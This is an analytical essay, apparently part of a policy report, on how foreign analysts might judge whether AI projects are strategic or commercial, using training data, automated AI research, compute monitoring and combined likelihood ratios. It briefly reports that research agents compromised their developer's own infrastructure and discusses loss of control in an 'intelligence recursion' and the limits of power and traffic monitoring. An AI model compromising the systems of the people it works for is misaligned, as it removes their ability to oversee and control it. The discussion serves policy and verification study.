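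Training data is easy to hide. A language model might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each take up 60 terabytes and fit on three large hard drives. If 100 million of those tokens came from weapons-test reports, they would make up one token in 150,000. Someone who copied all three drives could still miss the reports without knowing what to search for.

### What the data would reveal

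In pre-training, the first phase of training, most developers of language models use similar material, such as web pages, books and computer code. Finding that a project has collected such material therefore does little to show whether its ends are strategic or commercial.

Other data has few civilian uses. A radar signature is the pattern of echoes from a particular type of aircraft or ship, and a sonar signature is the sound a particular type of vessel makes. Armed forces need these signatures to recognise an enemy that is trying to hide its identity, whereas airliners and cargo ships normally identify themselves by radio. Classified imagery and weapons-test results are just as hard to explain commercially, because an ordinary company could rarely obtain them without a government's help. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the United States Munitions List, which sets out the military items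 under American export control, may already cover some of the data behind AI weapons.

Hickey rates outsiders' ability to tell civilian from military inputs as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for compute. The broad principles of the algorithms are public, but developers guard the details, and the finished weights are compact enough that someone could move them unnoticed. Compute rates higher because it leaves a physical trail. For example, only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so inspectors would know where to start counting.

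He gives data a low rating because pre-training data is too large and general to reveal much, and because an owner needs so little fine-tuning data that converting a civilian model is easy. But he also notes that fine-tuning data reveals more about the owner, so the rating seems right for an analyst looking from outside and too pessimistic for an inspector who can read that data.

Many datasets also fall between the obviously civilian and the obviously military:

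| Subject | Many civilian uses | Few civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Images labelled by crop or flood damage | The same images labelled by type of missile launcher |
| Software vulnerabilities | Published flaws and their repairs | Working attacks on a rival's military networks |
| Biology | Protein and genome databases | Results from testing germs as weapons |
| A rival's languages | News, books and subtitles | Transcripts of intercepted military radio |

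An analyst can learn more about the purpose of a satellite-image project from the labels than from the images. Hickey describes a model that recognises objects in general after pre-training and can detect important movements of an adversary's missiles after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data. Someone who knew only that a project had bought millions of images couldn't tell this model from one that forecasts harvests, but a list of the labels would be enough to distinguish them.

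Training data on software flaws is harder to classify as strategic or commercial, because a bank looking for weaknesses in its own systems needs much of the same material as an attacker. The choice of targets is a better indicator, since few businesses would collect attacks on equipment that only a foreign army uses.

Governments have judged some biological data by how dangerous it is. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. A company designing vaccines could cross the lower threshold as easily as a weapons laboratory, so crossing it is very weak evidence of a project's purpose.

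Ordinary text in a rival country's language is weak evidence of strategic aims, since any company that wants customers abroad will collect it. A model that is unusually good at a dialect few potential customers speak warrants closer examination, though linguists also collect data on such dialects for research.

The table's two columns would be identical for personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the information companies gather for targeted advertising is also valuable for surveillance and for choosing military targets. A shop can use a phone's location history to choose its advertisements, and an army can use it to find the phone's owner. An analyst with a complete inventory of the data still couldn't tell which use the developers intended.

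### Traces that reach outsiders

Models that interpret images often need people to label examples, and that work can leave a public record. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the American government, invited bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million and lasting up to seven years. NGA (2024) called it its largest data-labelling effort to date. A year later, NGA's *Contract Announcements* named Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, as the winner. The labels will help models find targets in satellite and airborne images, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025).

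The full amount would come to about $101 million a year, enough for roughly 1,000 annotators if each cost $100,000. Such a contract shows that an intelligence agency wants specialised data and how much it might spend, but not which developers will train on the labels. It is therefore evidence about the agency more than about any particular AI project.

Job advertisements for annotators with security clearances can show that a particular employer works with some secret data. They seldom show what the data contains, and a commercial company may need cleared staff to serve a single customer. The Decoder reports on a Pentagon plan, made public in March 2026, to let AI companies train separate military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to access it. If the plan goes ahead, cleared staff will become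 normal at large American developers.

Developers can also buy archives of old sensor recordings, such as radar images from commercial satellites. Insurers and shipping companies buy these too, so the choice of recordings is a better indicator than the purchase itself. Ten years of images of a rival's naval bases would be hard to explain by a commercial purpose. The seller knows what was ordered and may tell others. However, a buyer could hide its interest by buying the entire archive, and a state with its own satellites needn't buy anything.

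The last trace of the training data is the model itself, if the developer releases it. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks that use only a model's responses to test whether a particular record was in its training data. The analyst must already have the record, so testing for a rival's secret data requires someone to have stolen it. Testing what the model can do is more practical. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that British and American government institutes ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

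K3 did much worse than the leading American models at offensive hacking tasks but better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may explain the gap. K3's training might also have included less hacking material or less practice, and we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

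### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtered model therefore failed twice as many tasks, 19% against 9.5%.

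K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so the new model improved by 47.7 percentage points with the material removed and by 57.2 with it left in. About five-sixths of the improvement remained after filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the first phase, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company kept the general coding skills. Most of the new hacking ability therefore seems to have come from better programming skills. K3 may also have learned something about hacking in its original training that later filtering would not remove. Either way, a high score on a hacking test is poor evidence that a developer trained its model to hack.

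Moonshot has released the model, and the weights are due by 4 November, so outsiders can check part of its account. They can measure how well the model hacks and compare it with others. Confirming the filtering is much harder, because a score of 81% isn't suspiciously low when DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored only a little higher on the same test, at 85.7%.

Outsiders couldn't run the same checks on an unfiltered version that stayed inside the company. They know Moonshot's exists because Moonshot published its score. A developer that had trained an unfiltered version for an intelligence agency could release only the filtered one without mentioning the other, and every outside test would give the same result. Nothing suggests that Moonshot did this, and it needed the unfiltered version to measure the effect of the filtering.

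The removal is also weak evidence of harmless intent. AsiaOne reports that, a week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malware and restricting exports of those that help find software flaws. A Chinese company expecting such rules would have a legal reason to filter a model that foreigners can download, whether or not it filtered the models it offered customers in China.

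### Military use without military training data

Training data will become a less useful indicator if general models can do military work without military data. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the neural networks behind foundation models can't solve tasks outside the range of their training data, and that this is why AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune models on military data. Hickey expects general models to carry over to new tasks more easily.

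AI companies have fine-tuned models for military use, or at least planned to. After the Pentagon awarded its 2025 contracts, Anthropic spoke of working with defence teams to fine-tune its models' outputs on the department's data, and OpenAI offered custom versions for national security, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Both companies were already selling general models to millions of civilians. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the military fine-tuning data would have proof of a military product but almost no evidence about the main model's purpose.

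Other military work needs no special training. The Decoder reports that until the Pentagon's new plan, models could read classified data but not learn from it. An analyst could ask a model to summarize a secret report, as an office worker might with a sales report, and the model's weights would not change. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* mentions reports that American forces used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president and the attack on Iran.

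After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also moved Maven, a military system run by Palantir, from Claude to other general models within months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Such a quick change would have been difficult if Maven had depended on a model trained for years on secret data.

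Even a version made for the military may not have been trained on specialised data. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*), and a developer can make a model refuse less often without teaching it anything about weapons. The public learned of the request only because The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the contract documents. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

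So far the evidence favours Hickey for work with text and code. Khlaaf and colleagues have a stronger case for sensor data, because the web contains plenty of text and code but few recordings of foreign submarines. The NGA would have had little reason to offer up to $708 million for labels if general models could already find its targets. Training data will probably remain a useful indicator longest for projects that interpret radar, sonar and military imagery.

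### What a search is worth

If an analyst confirms that a project is training its main model on specialised military data, a likelihood ratio of about 20 seems reasonable. The ratio would be 20 if, for example, 40% of strategic projects and 2% of commercial ones did this, and it would raise a 2% probability of strategic intent to 29%. If the data went only into a side version for a defence customer, the ratio should be close to the 1.2 assumed earlier for military ties in general.

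Confirming such a find usually takes inside access. The table below uses the same 40% and 2%, but the detection and false-alarm rates are invented. A false alarm is a report of specialised data that isn't there, perhaps because a contract was mistranslated or a source lied.

| Search | Probability of strategic intent after a find | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inside access, detects 90%, no false alarms | 29% | 1.3% |
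| From outside, detects 5%, no false alarms | 29% | 2.0% |
| From outside, detects 5%, false alarms at 1% of projects without such data | 5% | 2.0% |

As with screening researchers, a false-alarm rate of just 1% is enough to make most reports wrong. An analyst should therefore treat a single report from outside as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, and should give almost no weight to an outside check that finds nothing.

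In principle, owners of AI chips could prove what they were not training on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to the chips that could verify claims about their use. A biology laboratory might show, without revealing its research, that it was analysing dangerous data but not training a powerful model on it. Someone would also have to ensure that the data couldn't be moved elsewhere for processing. The scheme needs chips that both sides trust and an owner willing to use them, so it wouldn't help a foreign service study a project that refused to cooperate.

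This indicator is easy to fake in both directions. An owner can hide military data by saving it for late fine-tuning, which leaves little trace outside the project, though the people who supply, label and handle the data will know. An owner who wants to look more militarily useful can advertise for annotators with security clearances or announce a labelling contract, though the lack of deliveries and payments may eventually expose the bluff. A state seeking a lasting lead through superintelligence may have no military data to hide, because mathematics, science and computer code would serve it better than sonar recordings.

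## Looking for automated AI research

A state that wants a lasting lead will probably want to automate its AI research, so that AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human labour. The proponents of MAIM want above all to deter the most advanced form of this automation, and the leading commercial companies say openly that they are working towards it.

### From an idea to the next model

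An automated research pipeline uses agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running programs and reading the results. Suppose a developer wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. One agent reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes a change to the training method. Others write the code and check it for errors. The agents then train a small model on chips reserved for research and compare it with a model trained the old way. If the change helps, they repeat the experiment at a larger scale. If it still helps, it goes into the training run for the next model. That model then takes over the agents' work, so the next round of research starts with more capable agents.

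OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much of this already happens. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of having, within a year, an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In September 2026 it said it had reached that goal and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June.

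People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

Those remaining human steps limit the speed of the whole pipeline. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents learn to do 80% of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. If the agents did their share a hundred times faster, it would still take about 21 days, because people need 20 days for the rest. If agents also did that last 20% a hundred times faster, the project would take one day. Real research would not speed up that much, because experiments take time to run, but automating the last human steps could matter more than all the earlier automation.

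### The proposed red line

Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion", and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, nominally equivalent to a million researchers. They think even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, which might give one state a strategic monopoly.

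Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state which started a full-speed recursion would probably lose control of it. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages, and a failure might leave no chance to try again. They add that starting one would alarm the state's allies as well as its rivals. They consider a recursion a more useful red line than "AGI", which is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. If a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation by themselves, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted".

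David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, objects that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that if those are wrong, states could agree on an earlier line. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist there, argues that standard models overlook how hard it is to divide research among many workers and recombine the results, and that this difficulty could delay or even prevent runaway progress.

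The red line is also weak because outsiders may not be able to see when a developer crosses it. A developer moves from assisted to autonomous research when people stop approving a few decisions, and its chips, agents and electricity bill can all stay the same.

### What companies say about it

Company statements are the easiest evidence to find. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that most frontier AI companies were planning for a recursion. They quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" if AI helped make smarter AI. They also quoted Altman, who had imagined doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

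The statements became more concrete in 2026. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's products and systems.

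Anthropic's safety policy measures progress by how fast models improve, because lines of code are a poor measure. Its threshold is met when AI contributes enough to research that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

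METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, had reached a similar estimate five days earlier. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its benchmark comparison gave only 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

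A foreign analyst could repeat the benchmark comparison on released models, but the results would lag behind the research and omit any model that a company withheld.

### How much compute goes to research

A large share of compute kept from users is not a strategic indicator, even though automated research uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. OpenAI has one of the most popular products in the world, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it divided its compute roughly evenly between research and users in 2025. In 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1 billion on compute for research and $1.8 billion on serving users, so users accounted for only about 31% of the spending.

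Most of the research share goes to experiments and other development work rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small part of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It is therefore normal for an analyst who adds up a developer's known training runs to find most of its chips unaccounted for.

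Outsiders would also measure the split between research and users badly. They would have to estimate a developer's total compute and subtract what its users need, which they would estimate from its sales. Suppose the true figures are 1,000 megawatts in total and 500 for users, so research gets 50%. An analyst who overestimated the total by a factor of 1.4 would put research at 64%, while one who underestimated it by the same factor would put it at 30%. Any error in the estimate for users would widen that range.

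Accounting differences make companies even harder to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move the chips used for this to research, and that Anthropic and OpenAI treated these sales differently in their accounts. If a developer used 500 megawatts for research and 300 for its own customers, while partners used another 200 to serve its models, research would take 50% of the total if the analyst counted the partners' use and 62.5% if not.

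Even an evaluator with inside access may not be allowed to verify how a company allocates its compute. METR's agreement with Anthropic included this verification, but Anthropic removed it from the scope partway through, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's report.

### Experiments and hiring

Automated research should let a developer run more experiments without hiring more people. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's compute had also grown, and more chips would let the same staff run more experiments even without AI agents. A foreign intelligence service would rarely see how many experiments a developer runs.

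The agents themselves use little compute. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of it a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. If 2,000 researchers used an average of $2,000 a day, the total would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Outsiders could not detect such a small share. The share may grow, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would equal the whole compute budget in just over five months, so either the growth will slow or research agents will become one of the company's main uses of chips.

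Automation can also increase suddenly. Willison (2026) notes that the median researcher's spending on agents rose from about $150 a day to about $600 within weeks, starting in late July. His best guess is that staff had just received access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company can give every researcher access to a new model in an afternoon, without adding buildings or employees that an analyst could notice.

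Job advertisements are easier to collect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) covers an analysis of 1,604 advertisements from Chinese AI laboratories. If a developer stopped recruiting people to write training code but kept recruiting people to choose experiments, it might have automated the first job but not the second, or it might be short of money. Growth in its compute would help rule out a lack of money, since a struggling company usually stops buying chips too.

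### What power and network traffic reveal

Workload classification means using outside measurements, such as power draw, to infer whether chips are training models or serving users. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes it from compute accounting, which measures how much computation took place, and from detailed workload verification, which establishes properties of the model or its training data. Classification would tell an analyst more than compute accounting but less than detailed verification.

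There is some basis for distinguishing a large training run from a chat service by power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. Their power draw rises and falls together, sometimes by tens of megawatts within seconds, and traffic between the servers is very heavy. A chat service is less synchronised. Its load follows its users' day, and it sends a steady flow of text to the outside world.

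| Workload | Power draw | Traffic between servers | Traffic leaving the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | High, with regular swings | Very heavy | Little |
| Small experiments | Uneven | Heavy within small groups | Little |
| Chat service | Follows the users' day | Light to moderate | Steady text to many users |
| Agents working for customers | Steadier, day and night | Light to moderate | Little for the work done |
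| Agents doing AI research | Steadier, day and night | Light to moderate | Almost none |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because both are inference. An agent testing a bank's software and an agent testing a new training method both read, reason, write code and run it, so only the text differs.

Traffic leaving the site is the best remaining clue, but agents make it less reliable too. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. In chat, nearly all of them go to the user. An agent that works for a customer for eight hours writes 1.44 million tokens, most of them working notes, and may send back a report of 2,500. Outgoing text falls by a factor of almost 600 for the same amount of computing. As customers move from chat to agents, a commercial site will look more like a closed research site.

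Modern training also makes it harder to tell training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Making the attempts is inference, so chips that appear to be serving users may be training the next model.

There is little published evidence that classification works. Scher and Thiergart describe methods based only on high-level measurements as speculative. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that predicting how hard a cluster should be working on a given task, and how much power it should draw, is an open problem. They add that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Some owners also use batteries to smooth out power swings and protect the grid, which hides the clearest sign of training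 even though they don't intend to deceive anyone.

Classification should work better with the owner's help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could first read the code while measuring the chips' power draw, to confirm that the chips are running a particular model for users. After that, the inspector would only need to check that the power draw stays close to this baseline. The inspector would need a new baseline whenever the owner changed the model, which leading companies do every few months.Later readings that matched the baseline would show only that the approved model was running, and a research agent could be using that same model.

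Another idea in their paper is to give a group of chips too little outside bandwidth to join a large training run. The chips could still serve users. They could also run research agents, which exchange mostly text and code, along with the small experiments those agents design.

Monitoring a company's power supply can miss a large change in how it uses its chips. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Based on OpenAI's percentages, the total fell by only about 2%.

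### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

If each agent kept the equivalent of one H100 busy, the whole run would have drawn about 8 megawatts with Abilene's mix of chips, or 1% of the power of that site's computing equipment. Even at ten times that level, it would have looked like a few days of heavy use. A power meter could not have shown whether the agents were studying fluids, repairing customers' software, looking for flaws in a foreign navy's communications or designing OpenAI's next model.

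Outsiders know what the agents were doing because OpenAI told them. Knowing the task isn't enough to tell whether the purpose was commercial or strategic, because a famous proof is good advertising, and organising 10,000 agents to solve one hard problem is also practice for organising them to do AI research.

### Danger without strategic intent

Pursuing automated AI research is weak evidence of strategic intent, because commercial developers want it as much as any state would. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of strategic frontier projects and 85% of commercial ones pursue it. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so finding that a project pursues it would raise the probability of strategic intent from 2% to 2.2%.

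Automated research may be a much better sign of danger than the developer's motive. If a company started a recursion to increase its profits and lost control, other countries would suffer as much as if an army had started it. If the company kept control, its government could take over the result. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. On this view, a rival should focus more on how autonomous the research is and how fast it is moving than on whether the developer wants revenue or power.

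Intent probably still matters for how a rival government should respond. A commercial developer answers to investors, customers, courts and a government that may be willing to restrain it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised its own research infrastructure. Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause in June. A rival government could therefore offer to match such limits, or press the company's home government to impose them. That is harder when the home government runs the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a race to tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind.

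Sabotaging a company could also remove the restraints that made it less dangerous, because its government might respond by putting the project under military protection and direction. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a related worry that states might attack too early because they misjudge a rival's progress.

Companies race too, so they differ from states only in degree. Zinner reports that Anthropic's policy recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Even so, the evidence supports using how dangerous projects are to decide which to watch most closely, and their intent to decide whom to approach and what to offer them.

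### Making developers report it

Since outside measurements reveal so little, several proposals rely on developers to report how far they have automated their research. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track this publicly. Its own publication suggests what they could report:

| Figure | What it would show | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used for research | How many experiments the developer can run | Power meters and a sample of jobs |
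| Agents' hours per human workday | How much labour the agents supply | Usage records |
| Share of tasks that need human help | How close the agents are to working alone | Records and staff interviews |
| Agents' share of planning | Whether people still choose the research | Records and staff interviews |
| Rate of improvement between models | Whether automation speeds up progress | Tests by outside evaluators |

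OpenAI uses a scheme that Epoch AI developed to sort its agents' work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A government worried about recursive self-improvement should care most about the first phase, because agents that write nearly all the code still depend on people if people choose the experiments.

METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest test so far of whether outsiders can check such reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version of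 Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, so the public statement was true, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

Readers can't repeat most of METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A foreign government is the kind of reader such redactions are meant to exclude, so it would have to trust METR, an American organisation that had access on Anthropic's terms.

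Rival states would want checks that don't depend on trusting the other side's evaluators. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a developer's declared work with measurements from its data centres. The developer would list its jobs, inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted, and power meters would show whether the listed jobs accounted for all the computing. Suppose the developer lists 10,000 jobs and lies about 100. If a rerun always exposes a lie, checking 300 jobs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false job. A determined cheat might design false jobs to pass the rerun, and detecting those is still an open problem.

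Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. They are also suited to detecting automated AI research, because staff will know if a developer has removed them from its research decisions.

Timing may be the hardest part. Anthropic told investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and later added that this had already occurred. An annual report would be little use if research sped up tenfold within months. Frequent reports of a few simple figures would be more useful to rivals. The share of tasks that need human help is a good candidate because it reveals little about a developer's methods. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as help, or each could understate its automation by counting every click of approval.

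## Combining the indicators and deciding what they justify

Until developers publish such figures, a foreign analyst has to judge a project from six kinds of indicator that differ greatly in their value as evidence. In the table, likelihood ratios below 2 are low, those between 2 and 5 are medium, and those of 10 or more are high.

| Indicator | Observability | Likelihood ratio | Cost of spoofing | Commonest innocent explanation |
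|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity beyond demand | High for size, low for who uses it | Low; medium for a tenfold gap with the chips running | Low to disguise the purpose, high to fake the size | The owner built ahead of demand |
| No products or publications | High | Low; medium for sudden silence on a subject with few civilian buyers | Low for a small front, very high for thousands of real customers | The product isn't finished |
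| Unusual security | High for fences and digging, low for isolated networks | Low; medium for isolating most of the compute or burying a training site | Low in money, but ordinary protection makes theft easier | The owner fears theft or sabotage |
| Military and intelligence ties | High in open countries, low in closed ones | Low for contracts; medium for seconded teams; high for state funding and control | Low for contracts, high for state control | The army is one customer among many |
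| Specialised training data | Very low | High in the main model, low in a side version | Low | A defence customer ordered its own version |
| Automated AI research | Low, apart from company statements | Low | Low | Every leading developer wants it |

The indicators easiest for outsiders to see mostly have the lowest ratios. Evidence that a state controls the results, or that the main model is being trained on weapons data, would count for far more, but an analyst would usually need a source inside the project to get it.

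### Multiplying the ratios

An analyst can combine several indicators by multiplying the odds by each indicator's likelihood ratio. This works only if the indicators are independent within each type of project. For example, commercial projects that show one indicator must be no more likely than other commercial projects to show the rest.

This example uses a project with a 2% base rate of strategic intent, or odds of 1 to 49, and five suspicious facts with illustrative likelihood ratios. The last two columns of the table show the probability of strategic intent after each fact is added.

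| Fact | Ratio | If all five are independent | If one customer explains the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only government users get its best models | 4 | 8% | 8% |
| Most of its compute is isolated | 3 | 20% | 8% |
| Most researchers have security clearances | 3 | 42% | 8% |
| A research group has stopped publishing | 2 | 60% | 14% |
| Capacity is seven times what sales need | 2 | 75% | 25% |

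If the facts are independent, their ratios multiply to 144. The odds become 144 to 49, which is a probability of about 75%.

But a single government customer could explain the first three indicators, since it might insist on exclusive models, isolated machines and cleared staff. Suppose 40% of strategic projects and 10% of commercial ones have such a customer, and only those projects reserve their best models for government users. Suppose also that all of them isolate their compute, as do 5% of the rest. Isolation then appears in 43% of strategic projects and 14.5% of commercial ones, a ratio of about 3. Cleared staff would have the same ratio if the same figures applied.

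But an analyst who has found the reserved models already knows that the customer exists. Isolation and cleared staff are then certain whatever the project's intent, so they add no evidence about it. Together the three facts contribute a factor of 4, so the total ratio is 16 and the probability is about 25%, although the project is the same in both columns.

To look for shared causes, an analyst can take the facts in pairs and ask whether it would be surprising for a commercial project that showed one to show the other too. Pieces of evidence can also come from the same source, as the two counts of DeepSeek's name in Chinese military records may have.

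Multiplication also compounds errors. If every ratio in the example is too high by a factor of 1.5, the correct total is 19 and the probability is 28%, even if the facts are independent. If every ratio is too low by the same factor, the probability is 96%. Random errors would partly cancel out, but one analyst probably made all five estimates, and a suspicious analyst would tend to set them all too high. The result also depends on the base rate, since the same five facts give 42% if 0.5% of comparable projects are strategic and 94% if 10% are.

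Facts that point towards commercial intent belong in the same calculation, and analysts who collect only warning signs will miss their effect. If this project also had years of audited accounts and thousands of independent customers, applying the ratio of 0.2 suggested earlier would lower the estimate from 75% to 37%.

### Changes and contradictions

Counting warning signs can rank projects in the wrong order. If a project shows all six indicators weakly, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 3, which raises a 2% probability to 6%. If a project shows only one strong indicator, that a state pays most of the costs and controls the results, the probability rises from 2% to 17%.

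A change is often better evidence than a lasting condition. The project's country, its founders' taste for secrecy and the habits of its industry were much the same last year, so they are poor explanations for something new. For example, isolating most of the compute has a likelihood ratio of about 3 as a lasting condition. But in a year with no known theft and no general tightening of security, perhaps 10% of strategic projects and 1% of commercial ones would newly isolate most of theirs, which would give the change a ratio of 10.

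Several changes at once usually come from one decision, so the analyst shouldn't multiply their weights as if they were independent evidence, but can ask what decision would produce them all. A company might withdraw a profitable product, isolate its best researchers and buy more chips in the same quarter. A theft doesn't explain this, because the company would tighten its security but keep selling the product. Nor does a shortage of money, because the company would stop buying chips. An all-out effort to train a new commercial model would explain all three changes, and a release, or at least preparations for one, should then follow within a year or so.

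Contradictions are useful because a cover story has to match records kept by others, such as power companies, chip suppliers and customers. Iraq said it had bought growth medium for hospitals, but its suppliers' records contradicted this. An AI site that calls itself a cloud business, gives off heat day and night and has no identifiable customers may have a hidden user. A ministry that boasts of a large national programme while its data halls stay cold is probably bluffing.

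Honest organisations contradict themselves too. If an analyst compares fifty pairs of records, and each pair has a 5% chance of disagreeing because of an ordinary mistake, the analyst has a 92% chance of finding at least one contradiction. It is safer to write down beforehand what the cover story implies, and then check those few points.

### Deception in both directions

A state that fears sabotage has good reason to make its AI seem less advanced than it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold suggests that China might do this by spreading false information, and that AI systems could help design the campaign. He considers this rational for China even though it would undermine deterrence, especially if the United States noticed.

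Exaggerating its strength is riskier for a state under MAIM, because pretending to race for dominance invites an attack on whatever it really has. The state might do better to claim that it has already succeeded, hoping rivals would no longer dare to attack.

If a state is hiding a large project, analysts should find chips, electricity and researchers with no apparent use, whereas if it is bluffing, they should find too few of all three for the project it claims to have. An analyst who suspects a bluff should therefore ask for proof of purchases and power use, while one who suspects concealment should look for purchases that don't fit the official account.

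Making convincing false documents, photographs and recordings used to require skill, and often an intelligence agency's help. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) warns that any official with a plausible job title who wants a second income can now make them with generative AI. Mulligan is a former CIA officer who works at RAND, and the article appeared in the CIA's journal, though it gives personal views.

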